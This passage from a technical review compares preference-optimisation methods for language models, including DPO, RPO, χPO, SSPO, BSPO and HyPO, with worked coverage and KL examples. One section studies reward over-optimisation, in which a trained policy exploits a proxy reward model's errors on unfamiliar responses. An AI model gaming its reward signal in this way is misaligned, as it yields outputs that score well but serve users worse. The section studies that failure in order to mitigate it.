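But C₁ and C₂ also contain the distance, measured with the same M, between the average features of the learned policy and those of π_cal. If the labelled pairs never differ along some feature direction, the paper's upper limit on that distance grows with N, and the bound can become vacuous. VPO's guarantee is therefore safest when the pairs vary along every feature direction, which is a stronger requirement than covering the optimal policy.

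Both theories also need to exchange the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards. Suppose two reward models fit the labels equally well, but one gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that picks each answer half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 under either model. If the reward is chosen first, however, the policy picks the answer with the higher reward, which is worth 0 under the other model. The exchange works if the reward class is convex, meaning that it also contains averages of its members, such as the one that gives both answers 0.5. Linear rewards satisfy this condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because a network of that size may not be able to represent the average of two others.

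### Offline experiments

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* tests the choice π_cal = π_ref in the offline setting only on an artificial problem with one prompt and ten responses. Averaged over ten runs, VPO's policy was consistently closer to optimal than a policy based on the best-fitting reward.

The language-model test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with 1,172 questions held out for testing. The researchers paired each correct answer with three wrong ones and trained Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat and Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps. They set β = 0.1, tried values of α from 0.01 to 10, and chose 1. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's stayed steady.

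In this test, the calibration policy was the set of correct answers, so VPO's extra term was supervised training on the correct letter. That could explain much of the stability, but the comparison had no baseline trained only on correct answers. The comparison also doesn't test forward KL from the reference.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One, based on Mistral, used UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. The other, based on Gemma, used a smaller mixture called Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10:

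| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, starting model | 7.19% | 4.69% | 5.09 |
| Mistral, DPO | 21.15% | 17.27% | 7.28 |
| Mistral, RPO | 23.28% | 21.01% | 7.38 |
| Gemma, starting model | 8.35% | 4.61% | 7.27 |
| Gemma, DPO | 15.36% | 13.69% | 7.69 |
| Gemma, RPO | 15.51% | 13.85% | 7.92 |

RPO led in every column, but its AlpacaEval advantage on Gemma was negligible. In direct comparisons on held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 examples per comparison, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

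Another Gemma experiment averaged the extra term over each response's tokens and weighted it by 0.2. RPO scored 49.9% on GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. On the coding test MBPP, RPO and DPO both scored 54.2%.

The preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO in both main experiments. It is unclear how strong the extra term was. Liu and colleagues report η = 0.005, which in their formula makes the ratio of the two pushes only 1.01 at the start. If 0.005 was instead the term's whole weight, the ratio would start at 2 for the Mistral model, where β was 0.01, and the higher log-probability would be easier to explain.

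Neither paper tests DPO plus forward KL from π_ref on a language model. The evidence for adding a supervised term to DPO therefore mostly supports imitating good answers and provides little support for EXPO's use of samples from π_ref.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that, without the convexity condition, DPO plus −log π_θ on reference responses no longer has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The paper measures coverage by

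C(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

which is 1 for the reference itself and large for a policy that often gives responses the reference rarely gives. Half of C(π) − 1 is a chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so penalising this divergence limits C(π) directly. Here are the two altered egg policies from earlier:

| New policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
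| Nearly drops "it depends" | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Jokes half the time | 1.61 | 0.64 | 12.1 | 25.3 |

Forward KL ranks the policies in the opposite order from C(π). The problem is clearer with a more extreme policy that halves every reference probability and puts the other half of the probability on a response that the reference gives one time in a million. Its forward KL is only 0.69, and would be the same if the response were a thousand times rarer. Its reverse KL is 6.2, and its chi-squared divergence is about 125,000. A large reward error on such a rare response can therefore outweigh the forward KL penalty.

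Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) penalises the sum of the chi-squared divergence and reverse KL. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty changes the implicit reward from β log z to β(z + log z), where z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The rest of DPO's loss stays the same, and training needs only labelled pairs. Suppose β = 1 and a response has a reward 5 higher than one that stays at its reference probability. DPO makes the first response 148 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while χPO makes it 4.5 times as likely.

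χPO's guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that both responses in each pair come from π_ref. To get V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ ε, the number of labelled pairs must then grow with C(π), however badly the data cover other policies, and the policy class need not be convex. Because C(π_ref) = 1, the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the paper proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on coverage of a single policy.

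### Proximalised preference optimisation

The other alternative needs neither a new divergence nor reference samples. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss already contains a regulariser. For one pair, let p be the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂, and let z now be the difference between their implicit rewards. Then

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½)·z + D(z) + log 2,

where D(z) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). The first term on the right favours the more popular response. D(z) pulls the implicit rewards together and does not depend on the labels. DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, which is why it leaves the total probability of those responses undetermined.

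The same formula explains why DPO increases z without bound when a pair has a single label. With p = 1, the first term is −z/2, while the penalty D(z) approaches z/2 − log 2 from above as z grows. The penalty therefore always grows more slowly than the first term falls, and the loss keeps decreasing. With a weight of α = 2 on D, and if these are the only two responses, the loss is instead lowest at σ(z) = 0.75.

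D needs no labels, so it can apply to every pair of possible responses. Guo and colleagues prove that when it does, any optimum multiplies the reference probabilities of all unlabelled and tied responses by the same factor, those of responses with a positive preference score by a larger factor, and those of responses with a negative score by a smaller one.

There are far too many responses to compute this sum. Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) therefore treats all the unlabelled responses as one *hyper-response*, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. DPO already computes the labelled probabilities, so this adds negligible computation. In Liu and colleagues' example, with α = 2, β = 1 and π_ref as the weighting over responses, PRO gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.08. With α = 1 there is no optimum, so α has to be chosen carefully.

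PRO thus fixes the absolute probabilities of labelled responses without forward KL, but it does not control how probability is divided within the hyper-response, which for real text contains almost all of it. Guo and colleagues argue that nearly every unlabelled response starts out so unlikely that a moderate increase would rarely matter. That is reasonable for any one response, but many could become more likely together. EXPO's regulariser would respond to such a shift if it made the reference model's usual answers less likely.

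Guo and colleagues considered adding sampled responses to the regulariser and decided against it. Generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it, and a limited sample would again leave most responses out. Sampling in advance, as EXPO does, is faster but still leaves out most responses.

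## Bandit experiments with out-of-preference data

A reward model can show which of two answers is better, even when no person has judged them. Stored reference responses can't do this, although they can keep a policy from drifting. To measure the benefit of a reward model, Li and Xu compared DPO with training against one, first on the labelled prompts alone and then on additional unlabelled prompts.

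The experiments use *contextual bandits*, small decision problems in which a program is given a context, picks an action and receives a reward. The context stands for the prompt and the action for the response. Because the experimenter sets the true reward, they can compute exactly how far each trained policy falls short of the best possible policy.

All three methods start from the same labelled pairs. DPO trains the policy on them directly. The second method runs RLHF on the same prompts, so the policy trains on its own responses instead of the stored ones. The third does the same on a separate, usually larger set of unlabelled prompts. OpenAI and Meta used such prompts for InstructGPT and Llama 2. Both RLHF methods need more computation than DPO but no more human labels. Unlabelled prompts are plentiful, and Li and Xu point to a public collection of one million from real chat users.

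### Reward, prompt and response errors

Leave the KL penalty aside, and let J(π) be a policy's expected true reward over all prompts. Training can only maximise an estimate of it, Ĵ(π). Li and Xu name three sources of error in that estimate:

- ε_r, the reward error, is the largest difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over all prompts and responses.
- ε_s, the prompt-sampling error, comes from averaging over the training prompts instead of all prompts.
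- ε_a, the response-sampling error, comes from averaging over a few responses instead of everything the policy might answer.

Suppose these add up to at most ε for every policy. If π̂ maximises Ĵ and π_best maximises J, then

J(π_best) − J(π̂) = [J(π_best) − Ĵ(π_best)] + [Ĵ(π_best) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] ≤ ε + 0 + ε.

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. For the reward-model methods, this gives a bound of 2ε_r + 2ε_s, with no ε_a term because the analysis treats the average over the policy's responses as exact. For DPO, the bound is 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a if we view DPO as replacing that average with the two stored responses. Extra prompts reduce ε_s.

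If 60% of users' questions are about eggs and 40% about rice, but 15 of the 20 training prompts are about eggs, the prompt error ε_s is 0.15. With 200 training prompts, 126 of them about eggs, it drops to 0.03.

The bound is much less useful for real text. ε_s is defined as a worst case over all reward functions with values between 0 and 1, including one that gives 0 on every training prompt and 1 everywhere else. If prompts rarely repeat, that function's training average is 0 and its true average is close to 1, so ε_s is close to 1 whether there are 20 or 20,000 training prompts. The bound is then about 2 or more, although no policy can fall short by more than 1. A useful bound would have to restrict the possible rewards and policies, as *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) does with linear rewards and policies. Even a tight pair of upper bounds would prove only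 that DPO could do worse.

### Where the gains came from

The experiments came in three versions. In the two linear ones, a list of numbers, or *features*, describes each prompt and response, and the reward model learns a weight for each feature. The policy either uses the same features or has different ones, which prevent it from expressing the reward model's preferences exactly. In the third version, neural networks replace the linear models. The table gives each policy's shortfall in reward, so lower is better:

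| Experiment | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, extra prompts | Share of the total gain that came without extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 | 83% |
| Linear, mismatched features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 | 93% |
| Neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 | 45% |

In the linear experiments, nearly all the improvement came from switching from DPO to a reward model and training on the policy's own responses. Extra prompts cut the remaining shortfall by only about 5%. In the neural experiment, using ten times as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones cut the remaining shortfall by 43%, more than the switch from DPO had.

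A likely reason for the difference is the number of parameters. A few labelled prompts are enough to determine a linear policy with a few weights. A neural policy can fit those prompts in many ways that give different results on other prompts, and the reward model's scores on new prompts help to choose between them. Li and Xu compare this with imitation learning, where a program can either copy an expert's recorded actions or infer a reward from them and use it to train in new situations. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that the second approach can work better when the situations change.

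On their code page, Li and Xu call out-of-preference data "key to unlocking the reward model's generalization power". This fairly describes the neural result, provided the reward model does generalise, but it is too strong for extra prompts in the linear tests.

The mismatched test also favours the reward model by design, since only the policy has the wrong features. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF, DPO and an online form of DPO can each beat the others, depending on whether the reward model or the policy can't represent the right answer. Giving the reward model the wrong features could therefore have reversed the ranking.

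All of these are toy tasks with only 20 or 50 labelled pairs, and the reported results leave out the best and worst random seeds, so small differences are hard to judge, particularly the one between 0.0688 and 0.0652. The reference policy was uniform, so it contained no information about which responses were sensible. A pre-trained language model contains a lot of this information, even for prompts without labels, which could make extra training on those prompts either less necessary or more effective.

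### Is DPO's disadvantage a sampling error?

The explanation based on ε_a is less convincing than the results. Suppose a policy answers "seven minutes" 90% of the time and "it depends" 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. Its expected reward is 0.9, but the plain average over the two stored responses is 0.5, an error of 0.4. That average is 0.5 for every policy. The formula Li and Xu give for DPO's approximation also doesn't weight the two scores by the policy's probabilities. Its reward term therefore doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the expression can't make the better response more likely. DPO does make it more likely, so it can't be maximising that expression.

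DPO's own derivation has no such step, so a policy flexible enough to represent the RLHF optimum has no response-sampling error to pay for.

The shared-features experiment makes a good test of this. Let φ(x, y) be the features, and suppose the reward model scores a response as w·φ(x, y). A linear policy in its usual form gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). With a uniform reference, the losses on a pair are

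- reward model: −log σ( w·Δφ )
- DPO: −log σ( β·θ·Δφ ),

where Δφ is the difference between the pair's features. If the best-fitting reward weights are ŵ, DPO's best policy has θ = ŵ/β. The RLHF optimum under the reward ŵ·φ is proportional to exp(ŵ·φ/β), which is the same policy. More prompts don't change it either, as long as the labelled prompts already vary along every feature.

With exact optimisation and the same β, all three methods should have tied, so the drop from 0.0865 to 0.0688 must come from something else, such as different penalty strengths or stopping before convergence. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the conclusion Li and Xu draw from it, that out-of-preference data helps even when the policy and the reward model have equal representational power.

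Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example better explains the mismatched case. When a policy can't represent the optimum, DPO's result depends on which responses happen to be in the labelled pairs, whereas the reward-model methods look for the policy whose own responses score best. Training on the policy's responses does produce the 42% drop in that test, but the drop arises because the policy class is restricted. Drawing more responses per prompt for DPO's supposed average would not fix the problem.

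### Anchors, scored responses and pseudo-labels

Methods can use unlabelled data in three different ways. The first is as an *anchor* that keeps the policy close to its starting point. EXPO does this with stored reference responses, and HyPO does it by adding to DPO a reverse-KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The second is to *score* responses with a reward model, which passes on what that model learned about quality. Li and Xu's method scores new responses, and preference distillation can do something similar with stored ones by training the policy to reproduce the reward model's scores. The third is to *pseudo-label* examples, in which a model predicts the missing judgements and training treats the predictions as labels.

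Hu and colleagues cite Li and Xu when explaining that EXPO's regulariser can use out-of-preference data. They say only that the earlier work argued for the merits of such data "in broader RLHF contexts", which is accurate. However, the bandit methods that benefited from this data used a reward model to score it, and EXPO has no reward model.

Suppose a new prompt has two responses with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform, as in the bandits. If training on other prompts has already led the policy to choose the better response 80% of the time, training with an accurate reward model and β = 0.5 would raise that to 88%. EXPO's regulariser, if it acts alone on this prompt, would lower it to 50%, because its target is the reference policy. Anchoring the policy to the reference on extra prompts could therefore undo correct generalisation in Li and Xu's bandits.

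Regularising towards the reference is more useful when the policy generalises badly. If the policy had learned to choose the better response only 20% of the time, the regulariser would bring it back up to 50%. With a reference that chose well 90% of the time, it would bring either policy to 90%. More prompts also give a better estimate of how far the policy has drifted across users' requests. This is a reasonable argument for EXPO's use of unlabelled data, but the bandit experiments don't test it. Hu and colleagues don't report comparing EXPO with and without extra prompts in the regulariser, which would test it.

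### Semi-supervised preference optimisation

Most recent language-model work in this area has focused on pseudo-labels because human comparisons are expensive. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at $10 to $30 each. Its method, SSPO, combines a few labelled pairs with many unpaired responses from ordinary fine-tuning data.

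SSPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy being trained, multiplied by β. During training, it uses the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled pairs to estimate the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them. It treats an unlabelled response as preferred if it scores above the threshold and as rejected if it scores below. The loss then pairs each unlabelled response with a hypothetical one that scores exactly at the threshold.

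Training starts with all its weight on the labelled pairs and gradually shifts weight to the pseudo-labels. The weight on the labelled pairs can fall to their share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some threshold separates every winner from every loser, but the proof requires the two sets of scores to be far apart. If both sets have tails like a normal distribution's with standard deviation σ, their averages must be about 9σ apart for the theorem to cover 611 pairs with 95% probability. The paper's plots show substantial overlap early in training. The practical method can tolerate some overlap, but even the best threshold mislabels 16% of responses when the scores are normally distributed with averages 2σ apart.

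Using a single threshold for all prompts is also a problem, because Bradley–Terry comparisons determine only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, while the threshold requires comparing scores across prompts. A routine answer to a simple question may score highly because its words are predictable, and a good answer to an unusual question may fall below the threshold.

The main experiment used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, or 611 and 6,113 labelled pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SSRM repeatedly pseudo-labels data for a reward model, and SPA generates and labels its own pairs:

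| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

On Mistral, SSPO trained on 611 pairs beat every baseline trained on ten times as many. But with 10% of the labels, its raw win rate was 20.7%, against 18.7% for SPA, so most of its 11-point lead comes from the correction for length. On MT-Bench it was level with the better baselines or slightly behind. On Llama 3 with 1% of the labels, SSRM was slightly ahead, and DPO did best in one of the tests on medical data. The claim that SSPO "consistently and significantly" beats all baselines is therefore too broad.

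It's also unclear how much the pseudo-labels contributed. The unlabelled responses came from UltraChat, a collection of fairly good model-written answers, and SSPO raises the probability of those that score above its threshold. In Lee and colleagues' example, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much as a similar UltraChat answer does. Supervised training on the same 20,786 responses might have taught it to do this too, but the main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

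A similar question arises in a toy test with noisy labels, where the task was to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest, with 1,000 unlabelled examples. When half of the labels were swapped, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 labelled pairs, compared with 57.1% for DPO, but fell to 56.3% with 100 pairs. An even mixture of right and wrong labels gives no information about which word to prefer, so SSPO's extra accuracy with 10 pairs must have another source, perhaps the model's initial tendencies or the make-up of the unlabelled set. Lee and colleagues read the test as showing robustness to noise, but it could equally show that the method barely relied on the labels when there were few of them.

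SSPO's pseudo-labels come from the policy's own scores, so they can't correct a mistake the policy is already confident about. If a bad answer scores above the threshold, training raises its score further. Starting with the labelled pairs and smoothing the threshold over time both reduce this risk, but neither adds an independent judgement.

Another model can supply the labels instead. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a method by Tao and Li (2025), who trained a small language model on labelled pairs, had it judge unlabelled pairs and used its judgements to train a larger model with DPO. The larger model sometimes performed as well as or better than one trained on human labels. The small model's mistakes are separate from the large model's, but any systematic bias in the small model still passes to the large one.

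One can also estimate that bias with *prediction-powered inference*, which runs the pseudo-labeller on examples that people have already labelled (*ABC-Align*, 2026). Suppose the labeller marks the longer answer as better in 72% of the human-labelled pairs and people do so in 60%, a difference of 12 points. If the labeller marks the longer answer as better in 70% of the unlabelled pairs, the corrected estimate of how often people would do so is 70 − 12 = 58%. The correction works if the labeller makes the same errors on both sets, but one cannot check this for prompts unlike any that people have labelled.

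### When the reward model is wrong

Li and Xu's analysis includes the reward error in every method's bound, as a quantity that shrinks with more labels but is otherwise fixed. In practice, the error depends on which responses the policy produces, because training favours responses whose scores are too high. Researchers call it *reward over-optimisation* when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

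Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this happens. They trained a "gold" reward model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it in place of human judgement. They relabelled 30,000 examples with the gold model and used them to train smaller proxy models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked its responses with the gold model.

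They also separated the policy's *supported* responses, in which each token could plausibly have come next in the reward model's training data, from its unsupported ones. When supported responses were compared with the starting model's answers, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons, close to its accuracy on held-out data. On unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so training increasingly relied on the proxy where it was less accurate.

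A rare response can do a lot of damage in this way. Suppose the reference gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, with true and estimated rewards of 0. The remaining 0.1% is a bad answer with a true reward of −1 and an estimated reward of 3. The RLHF optimum gives the bad answer 2% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.3. In general, a response with reference probability ρ gets most of the probability once its estimated advantage exceeds β·log((1 − ρ)/ρ). Testing the reward model on pairs of reference answers would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 500 would include the bad answer.

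When the policy shares its parameters across prompts, the reward model's independent errors on different prompts partly cancel. A systematic error, such as scoring confident-sounding answers too highly, pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt, so training on more prompts reinforces it.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which changes how PPO values each token. Normally, a token's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. BSPO keeps this rule for supported tokens but gives unsupported ones the lowest possible value. The policy therefore learns to avoid text that the reward model can't score reliably, and the ranking of supported responses stays the same once the policy uses only supported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any departure from the starting policy, including moves towards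 responses that the reward model scores accurately.

BSPO keeps the reward model's original next-token predictor, continues training it on the preference data, and uses it to decide which tokens are supported. This adds little computation and hardly changes the accuracy of the reward model's scores. In tests against PPO with and without a KL penalty, a constrained version of PPO, and two ensembles of reward models, BSPO achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxy sizes. Its gold reward kept rising at KL distances where the policies trained with a penalty had already begun to deteriorate.

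These experiments used a model in place of human judges, who are less consistent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may not be able to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably, which is a particular concern for unlabelled prompts. If every response is unsupported, BSPO gives them all the same low value, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Conditions for help and harm

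Suppose a new prompt has two possible responses and the policy fully follows the reward model. Training on scored responses then helps only if the reward model ranks the two correctly more often than a policy trained only on the labelled pairs would pick the better one, so accuracy above 50% isn't enough. With the accuracies from the BSPO experiment, a policy that already picks correctly 65% of the time would rise to 76% on familiar responses and fall to 58% on unfamiliar ones.

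| Use of unlabelled data | Helps when | Harms when |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor to the reference | The reference is better on those prompts than the policy's generalisation from the labelled pairs | The policy has generalised correctly and the reference is worse |
| Responses scored by a reward model | The reward model ranks the policy's current responses better than the policy does, and β is large enough to contain rare errors | The policy reaches responses that the model overrates, or the prompts are unfamiliar to the model |
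| Pseudo-labels | The labeller has information the policy lacks, and its errors are small or measurable | The labels repeat the policy's own mistakes, or the labeller's bias differs between labelled and unlabelled data |

A developer can check the condition for scored responses before committing to a long run. The check takes a few hundred human comparisons on new prompts, using responses from both the reference policy and a briefly trained one. An accuracy estimated from 400 comparisons has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 76% from 58%. The developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes, because the reward model may be accurate on the policy's current responses but not on those it gives after another thousand updates.

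## Coverage and the reverse-KL penalty

DPO's implicit reward, like a separate reward model, is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. *Coverage* measures how far a fixed dataset includes the responses a policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO need a stronger kind of coverage than RLHF does. They trace the difference to RLHF's bounded rewards and the KL penalty it computes on its own samples.

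### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues assume that both responses in each labelled pair come from π_ref, so a response that the reference never gives never receives a label. *Global coverage* requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π in the class, every prompt and every response,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo.

In words, no policy may make any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference does. In the egg question, the reference produces its rarest answer, the joke, 1% of the time. A policy that always produces the joke makes it 100 times as likely, which is the largest increase possible, so C_glo is 100.

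*Partial coverage* asks for the same thing only near the reference. For a radius ε, every policy with KL(π || π_ref) ≤ ε, averaged over prompts, must satisfy

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_ε.

With ε = 0.1, a policy can give the joke at most about 8% of the time, so C_ε is about 8. Policies far from the reference can have any ratio, which is harmless as long as training never produces them.

### The separation theorem

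Suppose DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε_r relative to the true reward over responses from π_ref. Song and colleagues show that, under global coverage, DPO's shortfall in the RLHF objective J is at most a constant times C_glo·√ε_r. The shortfall depends on reward errors on pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from DPO's policy. Each response is at most C_glo times as likely under either policy as under π_ref, so the mean squared error on these pairs is at most C_glo² times its value on pairs from π_ref.

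Without global coverage, the guarantee fails even if the reward error is small. Suppose there are three responses, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first two responses are labelled and have rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum is (0.73, 0.27, 0). Multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.9 and giving the rest to the third response produces the policy (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). The odds between the labelled responses are still exactly right, so DPO's loss is still minimal. The implicit reward of each labelled response is only 0.105 too low, a mean squared error of 0.011. But the policy puts probability on a response that has zero probability under the reference, so its reverse KL is infinite and J is minus infinity. IPO fails in the same way because it also leaves the total probability of the labelled responses undetermined.

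RLHF can't return this policy if its reward model has bounded scores. Let the scores lie between −R′ and R′. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so the RLHF optimum must earn enough extra reward to cover its own. The extra reward is at most 2R′, which gives

KL(π_RLHF || π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Every policy that exact RLHF can return therefore lies within that radius, ε = 2R′/β, and partial coverage is enough. The shortfall is at most a constant times C_ε·√ε_r.

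In the theorem, RLHF does better than DPO because it stays close to the reference policy, not because it explores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead explains the theorem by saying that online methods can find good responses that the data missed. But RLHF's reward model learns from the same stored labels as DPO, and the RLHF optimum never produces a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

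### How much the theorem separates them

The argument depends on the reward being bounded. If a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, RLHF would choose it every time and fail as DPO does. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during RLHF, while DPO has no natural equivalent.

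The penalty is also infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model practically never assigns. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, so that C_glo is a billion. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the radius for RLHF is 20, and a policy within it can give the third response about 97% of the time. C_ε is therefore also close to a billion, and the two guarantees are almost equally weak. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a modest KL can still have an enormous probability ratio, so partial coverage is only useful if C_ε is reasonably small.

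For real text, the radius constrains total probability more tightly than it constrains ratios. If the third response were gibberish with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, a reverse KL of 20 would limit it to about 3% of the policy's output, but the ratio at that limit would still be enormous.

Gopalan and colleagues doubt whether DPO could return the counterexample policy. The loss permits it, since no other policy would fit better however many labels the first two responses received, but training may not reach it. If each response has its own score, every DPO step raises one labelled response's score by as much as it lowers the other's. From equal starting scores, this increases the labelled responses' combined probability and makes the unseen one less likely. The unseen response becomes more likely only through some other effect, such as parameters it shares with the labelled ones.

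Gopalan and colleagues also point out that global coverage doesn't guarantee success. In their example of a one-parameter policy that DPO makes worse, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, so C_glo is only 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a small reward error, whereas DPO's implicit reward in the example puts the best response 3 points too low relative to the other two.

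### When labels on poor responses are enough

Shared parameters can also compensate for responses missing from the preference data. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy's log-odds depend only on one feature, the level of detail, which rises in equal steps from the first response to the third. From labels that compare only the first two, the policy learns how much each step of detail adds to the reward. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, DPO then gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labelled responses are less likely than under the reference, and the unlabelled best response is twice as likely.

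This makes likelihood displacement look less harmful, since a model whose labelled responses are all mediocre can improve only by moving away from them. Song and colleagues tested the idea with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features. They labelled 50 responses, leaving out the best one. Under both DPO and RLHF, the preferred responses lost probability on average while the unseen best response gained it. The result depended on the labelled responses varying along all 16 features.

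A second test used 500 independent responses, half of them covered by the labels. DPO raised the average probability of both good and bad responses in the unseen half. This is puzzling because the unseen half should lose probability under plain gradient descent with a uniform start and a separate score for each response. The result probably depends on some detail of the optimiser or of how the policy stored its probabilities. It still illustrates that, without shared features, the labels cannot be used to tell which unseen responses are good.

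### Why the direction of the penalty matters

Forward KL on stored reference samples, as in EXPO, keeps the third response at its reference probability if nothing else affects it. If something else raises that probability, forward and reverse KL differ in how strongly they penalise the increase.

Suppose there are three possible responses, with probabilities of about (0.5, 0.5, 10⁻⁹) under the reference and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) under the policy. Forward KL is about log(0.5/0.45) = 0.11, because the first two responses make up nearly all of the reference's probability and each has become 10% less likely. Reverse KL is about 1.75. The third response is 100 million times likelier under the policy than under the reference, so it contributes 0.1 × log(10⁸) = 1.84, and the other two together contribute −0.09.

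The table varies how rare the third response is under the reference while the policy still gives it 10% of the time:

| Reference probability of the third response | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.11 | 1.75 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.11 | 6.58 |

As in the earlier examples, forward KL hardly registers how rare the response is.

To see what this does in training, suppose a generalisation error makes the rest of the loss fall by a for each unit of probability that moves to the third response. If the penalty has weight λ, forward KL keeps that response rare only while a is below λ. Above that point, the response's share rises to about 1 − λ/a. Under reverse KL, its odds are about 10⁻⁹·e^(a/λ). The shares are then:

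| a/λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000002% | 0.00000016% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0000007% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.002% |
| 25 | 96% | 99% |

These figures follow from the definitions of the two divergences and do not appear in *The Importance of Online Data*. They show that a reverse-KL penalty can keep the policy from exploiting a reward error ten times the penalty's coefficient if the response is rare enough under the reference policy. With a large enough error, the policy puts almost all its probability on that response, whereas a forward-KL penalty always keeps some probability on ordinary answers.

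A forward-KL term therefore repairs the gap in DPO's loss, where the third response could take any share without penalty, and it heavily penalises a policy for abandoning the reference's usual answers. This heavy penalty is useful because DPO can have a large forward KL even when its average reward error is small. Song and colleagues prove this with a response that the reference rarely gives but whose implicit reward is far too high. If the reference gives it once in 10,000 times and its implicit reward is 10 too high, the mean squared error is only 0.01. With β = 0.1 and otherwise equal rewards, the policy gives that response almost every time, and forward KL is about 91. Forward KL only weakly penalises a smaller shift, in which perhaps a tenth of the policy's answers are ones the reference would never give.

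Forward and reverse KL also use different samples. None of the stored responses will be the one-in-a-billion response, so forward KL can reduce its probability only indirectly, by making ordinary responses more likely. One in ten fresh samples would be that response, so reverse KL would reduce its probability directly.

### HyPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds reverse KL on the policy's own samples:

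DPO loss + λ · KL(π_θ || π_ref).

They derive it by asking for the best DPO fit among policies whose reverse KL is at most 2R′/β. That constrained problem has the same partial-coverage guarantee as RLHF. Since R′ is unknown in practice, HyPO replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight a developer has to choose. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and compute DPO's gradient.
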